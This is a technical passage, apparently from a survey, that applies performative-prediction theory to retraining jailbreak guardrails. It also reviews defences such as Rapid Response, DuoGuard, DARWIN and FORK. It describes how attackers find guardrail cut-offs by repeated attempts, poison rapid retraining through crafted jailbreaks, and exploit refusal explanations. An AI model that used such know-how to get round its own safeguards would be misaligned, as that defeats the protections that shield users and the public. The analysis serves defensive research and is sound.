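- Joint smoothness, β: the slope changes by at most β when θ moves by one unit, and by at most β when a data point moves by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ: the slope rises by at least γ for every unit that θ moves, so the loss is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.

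Take two classifiers a distance d apart, and suppose the defender retrains each on the data it produces. By the definition of sensitivity, the two sets of data differ by at most εd. The first retrained classifier sits at the bottom of its bowl, where the slope is zero. On the second set of data, the slope at that same point can be at most βεd. In a bowl with a curvature of at least γ, a point with slope s lies no further than s/γ from the bottom. The two retrained classifiers are therefore at most

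(εβ/γ) × d

apart. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1 and every round of retraining brings any two classifiers closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one classifier is stable and that retraining approaches it from any starting point. After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original one.

With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds, which is more than a year for a guardrail retrained every week.

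These figures assume that the defender sees the whole data distribution. Perdomo and colleagues also proved a version for finite samples. It requires ε below γ/(2β), and the number of examples needed per round grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where δ is the desired precision and m is the number of dimensions in the data. For ten dimensions and εδ = 0.1, that is about ten billion examples per round, ignoring constants.

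### When an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In the table, y is the data that classifier θ produces, and C is a large constant.

| Missing assumption | Loss | Data | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | βyθ, with θ from −1 to 1 | y = εθ | Alternates between 1 and −1 |
| Smoothness | C × max(−1, yθ) + ½γ(θ − 1)² | y = εθ | Alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
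| ε below γ/β | (y − θ)² | y = 1 + εθ | Moves away without limit |

In the first example, a positive weight makes y positive, and the loss is then lowest at the most negative weight allowed. That weight makes y negative, so the next retraining makes the weight positive again. A weight of 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there. The flipping occurs for every ε above zero because the loss is a straight line in θ, so any nonzero slope puts its minimum at one end of the allowed range. Strong convexity, which mainly speeds up training in ordinary machine learning, can determine here whether retraining settles at all.

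The loss in the second example has a kink where its slope jumps, so no finite β describes it. In the third example, β and γ are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. When ε is exactly 1, each round of retraining adds 1 to θ, so there is no stable point. When ε is above 1, there is a stable point at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining moves θ away from it.

The theorem also requires ε to be finite, which rules out data that jump, as in the earlier example where the outcome switches between 0 and 1 at a prediction of ½. At least one stable point exists if ε is finite, the loss is continuous and convex, and the defender chooses from a closed and bounded set of classifiers. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable point remains tractable when the factor is slightly above 1 but soon becomes PPAD-hard as the factor grows, which means at least as hard as computing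 a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

### Tight in general, cautious for one filter

In the one-feature filter with λ = 1, the slope of the defender's loss is 2θ − z, which changes by 2 per unit of θ and by 1 per unit of z. So γ is 2, and β is also 2 because it must be at least as large as both rates. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for ε below 1, although this filter converges for every ε below 2.

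The theorem is nevertheless tight, meaning that no weaker condition on ε, β and γ alone would work for every problem. In the third example in the table, retraining fails exactly at the limit. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the speed is tight too, because on some problems retraining converges no faster than (εβ/γ)ᵗ. But many problems share the same values of ε, β and γ, and a condition that works for all of them has to be strict enough for the worst case.

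The theorem is too cautious for this filter because β includes how the slope responds to θ as well as to the data, while the proof uses only the response to the data. Khorsandi and colleagues state the assumption for the data alone, which makes β equal to 1 for the filter and gives the exact limit on ε, 2. Under the original definition, the theorem can never cover an ε of 1 or more, because γ cannot exceed β.

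*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives an exact condition for retraining to converge in a broader class of problems. In these problems, the expected outcome is b times the deployed prediction plus a part that does not depend on the classifier. The defender fits the outcomes by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges when b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and otherwise only if it starts at the stable point. The one-feature filter follows the same rule with b = −ε and δ = λ.

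A defender can therefore make retraining converge by increasing the penalty, however strongly people respond. With ε = 3, training the one-feature filter with λ = 2.5 instead of 1 ends the cycle between 0.5 and 0. The weight converges to 0.154, which makes the filter more lenient than the defender would like. The loss at that weight, measured with λ = 1, is 0.086, about twice the loss at the original stable point but far below the losses in the cycle.

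### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The dataset had ten features for each of 18,357 applicants, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could game three of the features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. The bank predicted default with logistic regression. Each applicant responded by shifting the three features from x to x − εθ, as the attackers do in the one-feature filter, which left their chance of default unchanged. The starting data were real, but the applicants' responses were simulated.

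Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Perdomo and colleagues had added a penalty that made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem's condition required ε to be no more than 0.027. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met this condition, but retraining also converged at some larger values. Repeated gradient descent behaved similarly but more slowly, although no value of ε met that method's stricter condition. In a smaller version with two features, retraining ended close to the leader's optimum at a low ε and oscillated at a high ε.

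The theorem's limit was so pessimistic partly because γ measures the curvature guaranteed for every single applicant. The loss on one applicant is flat in most directions, since many changes to the weights leave that applicant's score unchanged, so all of the guaranteed curvature came from the penalty. The average loss over thousands of applicants can curve much more, and the proof requires curvature only in that average. A bank could measure it on its own data and get a less pessimistic limit.

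The simulated response was also easy to handle. All applicants shifted their features by the same amount, whether or not they would default, and a bank that is free to move its cut-off can cancel such a shift without changing any weights. Jailbreakers, by contrast, disguise their prompts while most ordinary users do not, so harmful and harmless prompts come to look more alike, which moving the cut-off cannot undo.

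### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also bounded the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data. The bound is small if people barely respond, if the loss hardly depends on how they respond, or if the loss curves strongly in θ.

For the one-feature filter with ε = 0.5, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the two weights can be at most 0.5 apart. The actual distance is 0.062. With ε = 3, L rises to 3 and the bound becomes 9, which is useless for weights between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5, a related bound allows the two weights' losses to differ by up to 1.0. The actual difference is 0.006, and no weight between 0 and 1 has a loss above 0.625.

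The bound therefore allows very bad stable points. In an example by Miller and colleagues, the stable point has the highest performative risk of any available classifier when ε exceeds γ/(2β), and retraining still converges to it if ε is below γ/β. If θ can vary between −R and R, the best classifier's loss is lower than the stable one's by (ε − ½)R². At ε = 0.75, the gap is 0.25 for R = 1 and 25 for R = 10. This is consistent with the distance bound, because L grows in proportion to R.

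*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) argues that the word "stable" can mislead, and uses "fixed points of retraining" instead. It proves that retraining can end far from the optimum even for simple shifts in the data, and that the problem gets worse when each round has a limited number of samples.

### Retraining on all past data

The theorem assumes that a defender retrains only on data from the latest classifier. Many developers would also keep the older data, which can allow retraining to settle when it otherwise would not. In the one-feature filter with ε = 3, retraining on the average of all the data so far produces weights of 0.5, 0.125, 0.188, 0.195 and 0.198, which approach the stable point at 0.2 instead of cycling. The older data dampen the swings because each new round changes the average less than the one before.

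Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a general result of this kind that makes no assumption about how people respond. Instead of a single stable classifier, they look for a stable mixture. The defender keeps every past classifier and picks one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single classifier would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. If the loss is strongly convex and the defender retrains on all past data, then after T rounds the mixture is within

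G²(log T + 1)/(2γT)

of being stable, where G is the steepest slope of the loss. This holds even if the data jump. In the example where the outcome switches at ½, a defender who starts by predicting 1 and then retrains on all past outcomes predicts 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. The predictions approach the optimum at ½.

Pooling only the last two rounds also helps. In a version of the theory for neural networks, Khorsandi and colleagues proved that it raises the limit on the convergence factor from 1 to about 1.155. They also tried averaging over more rounds, but two gave the best guarantee.

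A stable mixture is a weak jailbreak defence if attackers can resend a prompt, because they can keep trying until the draw produces a classifier that lets it through. Farina and Perdomo assume instead that people respond to the particular classifier drawn for them. Pooling also slows the defender's reaction to new attacks, because after fifty rounds the latest data make up only a fiftieth of the training set. A stable mixture, like a stable classifier, can also be much worse than the leader's optimum.

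### Responses that depend on the past

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the response map depends on the previous data as well as the current classifier. For example, a fixed share of applicants might react in each round while the rest do not. The counterpart of a stable point is a stable pair, a classifier and a data distribution that both stay the same between rounds. Retraining converges to such a pair under similar conditions, and the distance bound becomes 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.5, this is twice the original bound.

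The extension still assumes that when two populations with different histories face the same classifier, the difference between them shrinks by at least a factor of ε each round. That is plausible for borrowers who gradually adjust their finances, but much less so for jailbreakers, who can keep using published techniques.

Hardt allows both the fixed part of the outcome and the strength of the response to change over time. As long as the convergence factor stays below a fixed number less than 1, the starting classifier eventually stops mattering. If the changes die out, retraining converges. If they repeat, retraining settles into a cycle with the same period. If they follow no pattern, there may be no single stable point, and retraining can only follow the changes. This last case seems closest to jailbreaking, where people keep discovering new techniques for reasons that have little to do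 with the latest guardrail.

### What a neural guardrail satisfies

The original theorem does not cover guardrails built from neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the network's weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by stating the conditions in terms of the network's predictions. For example, squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the weights. They also assume that the data depend only on the predictions, so two networks with the same outputs produce the same data. This assumption is a good fit for jailbreaking because attackers rarely see the weights.

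In the version by Khorsandi and colleagues, retraining converges if

√ε × M/γ < 1

where M is the steepest slope of the loss in the prediction, and ε now limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the predictions. For half the squared error on a score between 0 and 1, M and γ are both 1, so ε must be below 1. Strictly, the theorem also requires that averaging the predictions of two permitted networks always gives those of a third. Real networks do not satisfy this, and Mofakhami and colleagues prove only that retraining then ends up near a stable classifier.

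The harder requirement is that a new classifier may change how common each kind of input is but may not lead to any entirely new kind. This is because the theorem measures shifts with the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one distribution contains something that the other lacks. Mofakhami and colleagues meet this requirement by modeling rejected applicants who redraw some of their features from the existing population. They suggest that the model could also describe people who edit a social media post after a filter rejects it. Some jailbreakers behave like this, trying one known template after another, but others violate the requirement by inventing new kinds of prompts.

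Under Hardt's formula, if the defender can fit any pattern and no kind of input appears or disappears entirely, the retrained classifier depends only on the correct answer for each input, however common each kind of input becomes. Whether a prompt is harmful depends mostly on its text, and deploying a guardrail does not change the correct answer for a given prompt. The formula's b is then zero, and a sufficiently flexible guardrail would settle after one retraining, however the attackers responded. Real guardrails keep needing updates largely because attackers write prompts that the training data did not cover.

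There is very little evidence from real deployments on how much these violations matter. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how people responded to a series of deployed models. Most experiments, like the one on credit scoring, add a simulated response to a fixed dataset. The survey also describes repeated retraining as practical only when new samples are easy to obtain. Samples for a guardrail are often hard to obtain, because someone has to find and label the attacks that got through.

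### Attackers near a hard threshold

Many guardrails score each prompt and block it if the score exceeds a cut-off. A best-responding attacker makes the smallest change that gets the prompt through, and Kehrenberg and colleagues list this behavior as one possible response map. Hard cut-offs can make responses jump. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the actual graduation rate changes abruptly there.

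For attackers, the sensitivity can still be finite if they differ enough from one another. Suppose a guardrail blocks prompts whose level of a suspicious feature is above τ, and attackers will lower their level by at most d to get through. Attackers whose natural level is between τ and τ + d move to τ, and those above τ + d leave their prompts unchanged. If the defender lowers the cut-off by a small amount h, most of the attackers at τ lower their level by h too. The few who were already near their limit give up and return to their natural level, about d higher.

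If at most a share p of attackers have natural levels within any one-unit range, the first group is at most a share pd and the second at most ph. The average movement is then at most about 2pdh, so the sensitivity is about 2pd. But if the attackers all copied the same prompt from a forum, they all have the same natural level. A tiny change in the cut-off can make them all give up at once, and no finite ε describes their response.

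Even a finite ε does not guarantee a stable cut-off. The attackers who changed their prompts are all exactly at τ. A defender who counts missed attacks and false refusals could block them all by lowering the cut-off very slightly, with almost no extra false refusals. So a cut-off is never stable when attackers are gathered at it. The convergence theorem does not apply here because it requires a smooth loss, and a count of errors jumps as the cut-off moves.

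Attackers who do not know exactly where the cut-off is will stop at various distances below it. The defender can then no longer catch them all by moving the cut-off slightly, and a stable cut-off becomes possible. Jailbreakers usually start without knowing the exact cut-off, but a guardrail that allows unlimited attempts gradually lets them find it.

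## Defenders and attackers who update at different speeds

Attackers need time to find a guardrail's cut-off by trial and error, and the company that runs the guardrail may deploy a new version before they succeed. The models discussed so far don't account for this timing. Perdomo and colleagues assume that attackers have fully adapted before the defender collects new data, and the spam games fix in advance who moves first. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates, and that the slower side leads.

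In their spam filter example, if a provider leaves the filter in place for many months, spammers do best to study it and write emails that get past it, so the provider leads and the spammers follow. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's clicks for the week depend mostly on how the filter is retrained in response to those emails, rather than on the filter that was running when the spammer wrote them. Spammers then do best to choose emails with that response in mind, which makes them the leaders. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares because of the shortage, and logging back on.

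### Two convergence results

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates τ times. The attackers' pace is fixed, and the defender chooses whether to be faster or slower. Neither side knows the other's loss function. L is again the defender's loss and R the attackers' loss. Besides the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the defender leads, there is now one in which the attackers lead by choosing the μ that minimises R(μ, defender's best response to μ).

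Attackers in this model learn gradually instead of best-responding at once. Zrnic and colleagues assume only that they have "no regret", which means that their average loss approaches the loss of the best single action they could have stuck to:

- slow defender: average of R(μ, θ) over the τ updates in an epoch → lowest R(μ, θ) for that θ, as τ grows
- fast defender: average of R(μ, defender's reply to μ) over all epochs → lowest R(μ, defender's reply to μ), as the number of epochs grows

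If their loss is convex, attackers can meet the first condition by making small improvements against the current filter. The second is harder to meet because they have to learn how retraining responds to their actions. Both conditions also compare the attackers with a fixed list of possible actions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that this comparison does not work when the available actions vary over time, as they do when different people can change different features. It also fits jailbreakers badly, since their list grows whenever somebody invents a technique.

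The slow defender does not know the slope of the performative risk, so it deploys a randomly altered version of the classifier, waits for attackers to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to decide which way to move the parameters. If the performative risk is convex, the total excess loss over T epochs, compared with the leader's optimum, grows no faster than √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters. The average excess per epoch is therefore bounded by a term that shrinks like √d/T^(1/4), and halving this bound takes sixteen times as many epochs. Attackers need not adapt fully within each epoch. If they use gradient descent, start each epoch where they stopped in the last one, and have a loss that curves enough, epochs of a fixed length are enough.

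Updating slowly does not by itself bring the defender to this optimum. A company that fits a new guardrail to the latest attacks every six months is still doing repeated retraining, which leads to the stable point if it converges. To gain from leading, the company would have to search for the optimum by trying different guardrails in deployment, and it could not finish that search with billions of parameters and months per trial.

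The fast defender has an easier task because ordinary retraining is enough. Between attacker changes, the classifier converges to the best response to the current attacks, and the defender needs no model of what attackers want. If the attackers meet the second condition and change their behavior continuously, the average losses of both sides approach those of the equilibrium in which attackers lead. Continuity means that a slightly different history would lead to only slightly different attacks. This seems doubtful for jailbreaking, where one lucky prompt can reveal a new family of techniques.

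### Why both sides can prefer that attackers lead

In a zero-sum game, a player does at least as well by following as by leading, because the follower sees the other side's move before choosing. Strategic classification is rarely zero-sum, and Zrnic and colleagues found two standard problems in which both sides do at least as well when the attackers lead as when the defender leads.

The mechanism is easiest to see in linear regression. Suppose a group of people wants high predictions, and each person can shift their features by a distance of up to B. If the defender leads, the group shifts by the full B. If the group leads with a shift of size C, the defender replies by giving less weight to the shifted features, and the group's gain is proportional to C/(1 + C²), which is largest at C = 1. With a bigger shift, the defender discounts the features so heavily that the group gains less. For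 B = 2 and true weights of length 1, both sides do better when the group leads, because it shifts by 1 instead of 2. The group gains 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the defender's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.25 instead of 0.4.

In logistic regression, only people with a negative label, such as borrowers who will default, shift their features. Suppose that the defender would lead with θ′ and that they would respond with μ′. If they lead with μ′ instead, the defender's best reply is again θ′, so they can always get at least what they got as followers. The defender's side of the proof uses the fact that the shift that helps these people most also does the defender the most damage. Let μ* be their choice when they lead. For every θ,

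L(μ*, best reply to μ*) ≤ L(μ*, θ) ≤ largest L(μ, θ) over all μ

The last quantity is what the defender would lose by leading with θ, so following is never worse.

Zrnic and colleagues checked this on simulated data, with 100 examples and 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates each. When people could shift by up to 2 and either 10% or 50% of them had a positive label, both sides clearly did better if the attackers led. When 90% had a positive label, or when the maximum shift was 1, the two equilibria coincided. The pattern was similar when a penalty on shifts replaced the limit. The simulations agree with the theory but give little indication of how soon a real contest would reach equilibrium; at one epoch a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years.

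### From loan applicants to jailbreakers

Harmless requests, which correspond to the positive label here, make up nearly all of a guardrail's traffic. The simulated case closest to this is therefore the one with 90% positive labels, where the order of play made no difference.

The defender's preference also depends on how its loss is defined. For example, in the one-feature filter with a = λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, attackers who lead choose their level z knowing that the defender will then fit the weight θ to it. Under the original loss, ½(θ − z)² + ½θ², the defender sets θ = z/2, so the attackers minimise z²/2 + (z − 1)² and choose z = 0.667. Under the loss −θz + ½θ², which credits the defender for the trouble the filter causes attackers, the defender sets θ = z and the attackers choose z = 0.5.

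| Defender's loss | Who leads | Weight θ | Attackers' level z | Defender's loss | Attackers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(θ − z)² + ½θ² | Defender | 0.462 | 0.769 | 0.154 | 0.408 |
| ½(θ − z)² + ½θ² | Attackers | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| −θz + ½θ² | Defender | 0.500 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.438 |
| −θz + ½θ² | Attackers | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.125 | 0.500 |

Both sides prefer that the attackers lead under the first loss, as in logistic regression, and that the defender leads under the second. The proof for logistic regression does not cover the second loss, because attackers who are penalized for disguise no longer choose whatever hurts the defender most.

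The model also treats the attackers as one player, although their advantage depends on each of them showing restraint. In the linear regression example, the group does best with a shift of 1, but each member would gain by shifting the full 2, since one person hardly affects the next classifier. Drivers who know each other can organise a joint log-off, but strangers who trade prompts on a forum cannot stop one another from using a jailbreak so often that the company notices it. Someone who finds a technique alone can lead in the sense of the model by keeping it secret and using it sparingly.

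The theorem for the fast defender also lets the number of fast updates per epoch go to infinity, so attacks that succeed before the classifier catches up disappear from the average loss. A bank can absorb a few bad loans before its next update, but if a guardrail is meant to stop a model from helping with weapons, the answers that get out before the update may do all of the harm.

### A guardrail that retrains after one example

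*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies block each new kind of jailbreak soon after seeing it, instead of looking for a guardrail that withstands every jailbreak. This is the fast defender's strategy. When monitoring finds a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many variants of it with other harmful requests, a step the paper calls proliferation. The company then retrains the guardrail on these variants together with harmless prompts.

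They tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies and three language models, with the guardrail Llama Guard 2 screening prompts. For each strategy, the defender saw one or a few successful examples and generated 1,000 variants. New attacks came either from the same strategy or from an altered version that the defender had not seen. For instance, if a strategy hid requests in a code, the altered version used a different code.

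Fine-tuning the guardrail worked best of the five methods compared. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the altered ones. Much of this reduction came from proliferation. The average success rate over both kinds of attack was 12% with no variants and about 1.3% with the full number. Filters made of text patterns did nearly as well as fine-tuning on the original strategies but much worse on the altered ones.

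The fine-tuned guardrail refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues add that this result probably makes the guardrail look better than it is, because the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of conversations, which the original Llama Guard 2 had most likely never seen.

These numbers show that a defender can get close to a best response from very little data, even when attackers have changed their strategies slightly. They don't show how attackers would respond to the retrained guardrail, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered strategies in advance and nobody designed an attack against it. The benchmark also measures speed in examples rather than hours, and it assumes that someone detects each successful jailbreak afterwards. For the approach to reduce real misuse, Peng and colleagues write, companies must find new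 jailbreaks and respond before malicious users exploit them, and no single failure can be catastrophic.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has updated since April 2026 with a largely automatic system. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. AI agents then write and check about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and retrain the guardrail. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. On six of the new threats, the updated guardrail outperformed fixed ones with up to five times as many parameters.

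The old process could handle three or four new threats a month, so it would have fallen steadily further behind with 15 in two months. The new one keeps up, though not by a wide margin. If the threats arrived evenly, one came every four days, and if the 16 to 24 hours are clock time, Sangfor was working on an open gap for between a sixth and a quarter of the period. That excludes the time before staff confirmed each threat, and some gaps surfaced only because customers reported them. Ming and colleagues also criticise an earlier updating system, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), for retraining only when a prompt looks unusual, because harmful requests in ordinary language may never trigger retraining.

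Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know about the retraining might exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can corrupt the guardrail through the jailbreaks it learns from. These attackers are leaders in Zrnic and colleagues' sense, because they choose prompts for their effect on the retrained guardrail. A defender who retrains quickly and without review gives them more control over the next classifier.

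### DuoGuard and its simulated opponent

Other developers train the guardrail and its opponent in turns before deployment, using a language model in place of the attackers. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail classifier called DuoGuard this way in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. A generator rewrites a prompt already labelled safe or unsafe, possibly in another language, so that the label stays correct but the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier trains on the rewritten prompts it misclassified, the generator trains to produce more of them, and the cycle repeats.

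Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The two sides play a minimax game over

average of −log p − ρ × (divergence of the generator from its starting version)

which the classifier tries to make small and the generator tries to make large. The number ρ penalises the generator for moving away from its starting version, much as ρ penalised spammers for changing their messages. The generator's best response multiplies the original probability of each text by (1/p)^(1/ρ) and rescales, so texts that the classifier gets wrong become more common.

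Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that alternating best responses converge to it. The existence proof again uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. The convergence proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, as Perdomo and colleagues do, and like theirs it requires a weak enough response. It assumes that there are finitely many possible texts, the classifier gives every label at least some minimum probability, every text has at least some minimum probability of appearing, and ρ is large enough.

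The proof requires a very large ρ. If there are N possible texts, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/N, and the less likely of two labels has a probability of at most ½. Putting these limits into the proof's formula gives a convergence factor of at least 8N/ρ. The factor must be below 1, so ρ must exceed 8N. With only a million possible texts, ρ would have to exceed eight million. A text whose correct label the classifier considers almost impossible (p = 0.001) would then become less than 0.0001% more common. So the theorem guarantees convergence only for a generator that hardly responds to the classifier. The game may well converge for smaller ρ, but this proof does not show it.

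The practical algorithm also differs from the theorem in that it retrains the classifier from scratch each round, using the original data plus the misclassified texts collected so far. Deng and colleagues report improvement over two rounds, which is too few to tell whether the process has settled.

DuoGuard, a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, had an average F-measure of 74.9 out of 100 on six English safety benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 averaged 63.4 and the 1-billion version 45.2, though the larger one did better than DuoGuard on two of the six. On the same benchmarks in German, DuoGuard averaged 71.9, against 61.3 for the larger LlamaGuard. The method was mainly meant to make up for the shortage of safety data in languages other than English, and the scores suggest that it succeeded. They do not measure resistance to attack, because the benchmark prompts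 were fixed before the classifier was trained.

### Co-trained defenders in 2026

Newer projects use stronger opponents. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) freezes each side while the other trains, and mixes harmless prompts into the defender's training so that it cannot win by refusing everything. In *GPT-Red* (2026), defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a frozen one. In both projects the defender is the language model itself, not a separate guardrail.

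*DARWIN* trains a guardrail against an automated attacker. Each round, the attacker disguises harmful and harmless prompts to fool the current guardrail, which then trains on both so that it doesn't treat a disguise alone as evidence of harm. The final guardrail caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all harmless ones on six standard datasets. The procedure resembles repeated retraining, but the attacker's pool of techniques grows each round, partly from public sources. Convergence theorems that rely on a fixed response map therefore do not apply.

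The loop also provides direct evidence that resisting one simulated attacker doesn't guarantee resisting another. Two earlier projects had trained language models against attackers of their own, and the models had learned to resist them. The *DARWIN* attacker still succeeded more than 92% of the time against every one of these models. Human attackers differ from a simulated attacker in more ways than simulated attackers differ from one another. Nobody penalises them for straying from a starting point or labels their prompts in advance, and they don't stop when training ends.

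*FORK*, which guards AI agents that use tools, trains each side against a mixture of the other side's past and present versions, which may make a simulated opponent more useful. With this mixture, attackers who adapted to the finished guardrail succeeded in 31.1% of cases in one configuration, compared with 35.8% when the training attacker never learned and 36.2% when each side trained only against the newest opponent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly luck.

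A fixed test can hide much larger differences. *FORK* includes results for another guardrail, TS-Guard, protecting the same agent. Prewritten attacks succeeded 5.3% of the time, while attackers who read the guardrail's feedback and adapted succeeded 54.6% of the time. The second test also gave attackers more entry points and more attempts, so adaptation accounts for only part of the gap.

### Comparing the two intervals

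Which theory fits a guardrail depends on how its update interval compares with the time attackers need to find a new technique and spread it. The update interval should run from the first successful use of a technique to the release of a version that blocks it. A company that retrains every night but takes a month to notice an attack has an interval of about a month.

If the defender updates much more slowly than attackers adapt, the defender is the Stackelberg leader. This applies to every guardrail that its developers train once and leave unchanged, whatever opponents they simulated beforehand. The relevant measure is such a guardrail's performative risk, which a benchmark of old attacks will understate.

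If the defender updates much faster than attackers adapt, the attackers lead, and plain retraining is the right method. The remaining concerns are how much harm attackers do before each update and whether they can manipulate the retraining. Peng and colleagues had this case in mind.

When the defender and attacker update at similar intervals, neither of the theorems by Zrnic and colleagues applies, because both require one side to be much faster. Sangfor's guardrail seems to be in this position, since its updates take about a day and Ming and colleagues report that new attack variants appear daily. The weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues propose may be in the same position. The conditions for repeated retraining matter most in these cases, because each side keeps responding to a version of the other that is already changing.

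Defenders can slow down attackers' updates as well as speed up their own. In the *FORK* experiments, a guardrail that explained its refusals, without any training in what to reveal, helped attackers work out what to try next. They succeeded in 39.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% against a guardrail that gave a fixed message.

The same guardrail can also be the leader against some attackers and the follower against others. Someone rewording a single prompt may need only minutes, far less than any retraining cycle, while a technique that works across a whole domain may take weeks to find. If the discoverer keeps the technique private and the company never detects it, the company's update interval for it is infinite, however often the company retrains.

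## A jailbreak guardrail modelled as a self-consistent fixed point

The theorems by Zrnic and colleagues do not determine where retraining will lead when a guardrail and its attackers change at about the same pace. Zhu and Han study the retraining process, looking for a guardrail that fits the attacks it provokes and for conditions under which repeated retraining will lead to such a guardrail.

Their guardrail is a linear filter on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A linear filter is fast, so companies can use one as a first screen before slower checks. The defender updates the filter by retraining it repeatedly.

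### The chance constraint

Let ξ be the embedding of a prompt and y its label, +1 for harmless and −1 for malicious. The filter has weights w, which take the place of θ. It computes the score w·ξ, passes the prompt if the score is positive and blocks it if the score is negative. The product y(w·ξ) is the prompt's margin. It is positive when the verdict is right, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. The defender wants to

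- minimise ½‖w‖²
- subject to a margin of at least 1 on at least a share 1 − q of the prompts in D(w)

The second line is a chance constraint, and q is the failure rate the defender tolerates. Small weights are desirable because a prompt with a margin of 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so reducing ‖w‖ widens the gap. The resulting filter is a support vector machine that is allowed to misclassify a few prompts.

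Since D(w) depends on w, Zhu and Han replace this problem with a search for a self-consistent filter:

- w* is the lightest of all filters that meet the constraint on D(w*)

The paper calls w* a performative solution, and it is a performatively stable point. A Stackelberg leader would solve the problem as first written, which can give a smaller ½‖w‖². Suppose a filter has two weights, and a new filter meets the constraint on the current data if its first weight is at least 1 minus the current second weight. The second weight only discourages attackers and catches nothing in the current data, so retraining always sets it to 0. Retraining therefore ends at the weights (1, 0), where ½‖w‖² is 0.5. The leader would take the discouragement into account and choose (½, ½), where ½‖w‖² is 0.25.

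A single tolerance q also covers both missed attacks and wrongly refused harmless prompts. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic and q is 1%, a filter can meet the constraint while letting every attack through. It can also meet the constraint while wrongly refusing almost 1% of all traffic, more than twice the 0.38% that limited the use of Anthropic's earlier guardrail. Separate limits for the two errors would avoid this but make the problem harder to solve.

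### Existence

Zhu and Han's existence theorem assumes that the permitted filters form a closed, bounded, convex set, that D(w) changes continuously with w, and that no prompts lie exactly at the required margin. It also assumes that whichever filter the defender deploys, some permitted filter meets the constraint on the resulting data. They then apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule that assigns each old filter its set of best new filters. Under suitable conditions, some filter belongs to its own set, so it is among the best filters for the data that results from deploying it.

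One of those conditions is that every assigned set is convex, which Zhu and Han do not establish. It can fail because the filters that satisfy a chance constraint often do not form a convex set, even when each prompt's own constraint is convex (see the review by Geng and Xie, 2019, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*).

The omission matters because the assumptions can all hold when no setting is self-consistent. Their general framework allows guardrails other than linear filters, such as one with a single setting s between −1 and 1, where the defender prefers s close to 0. Catching attacks of type A takes a setting of about ½ or more, catching type B takes about −½ or less, and harmless prompts always pass. At s = 0, each type makes up exactly a share q of traffic. Attackers shift slightly toward whichever type the current setting misses. If s is positive,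 type B exceeds q and the defender has to switch to about −½. If s is negative, type A exceeds q and the defender has to switch to about ½. At 0 the defender would miss both types, which together exceed q, so 0 is not a solution either.

A stable filter exists if every D(w) has a unique best filter that changes continuously with w. Zhu and Han assume a unique best filter when they analyze convergence.

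### The contraction condition

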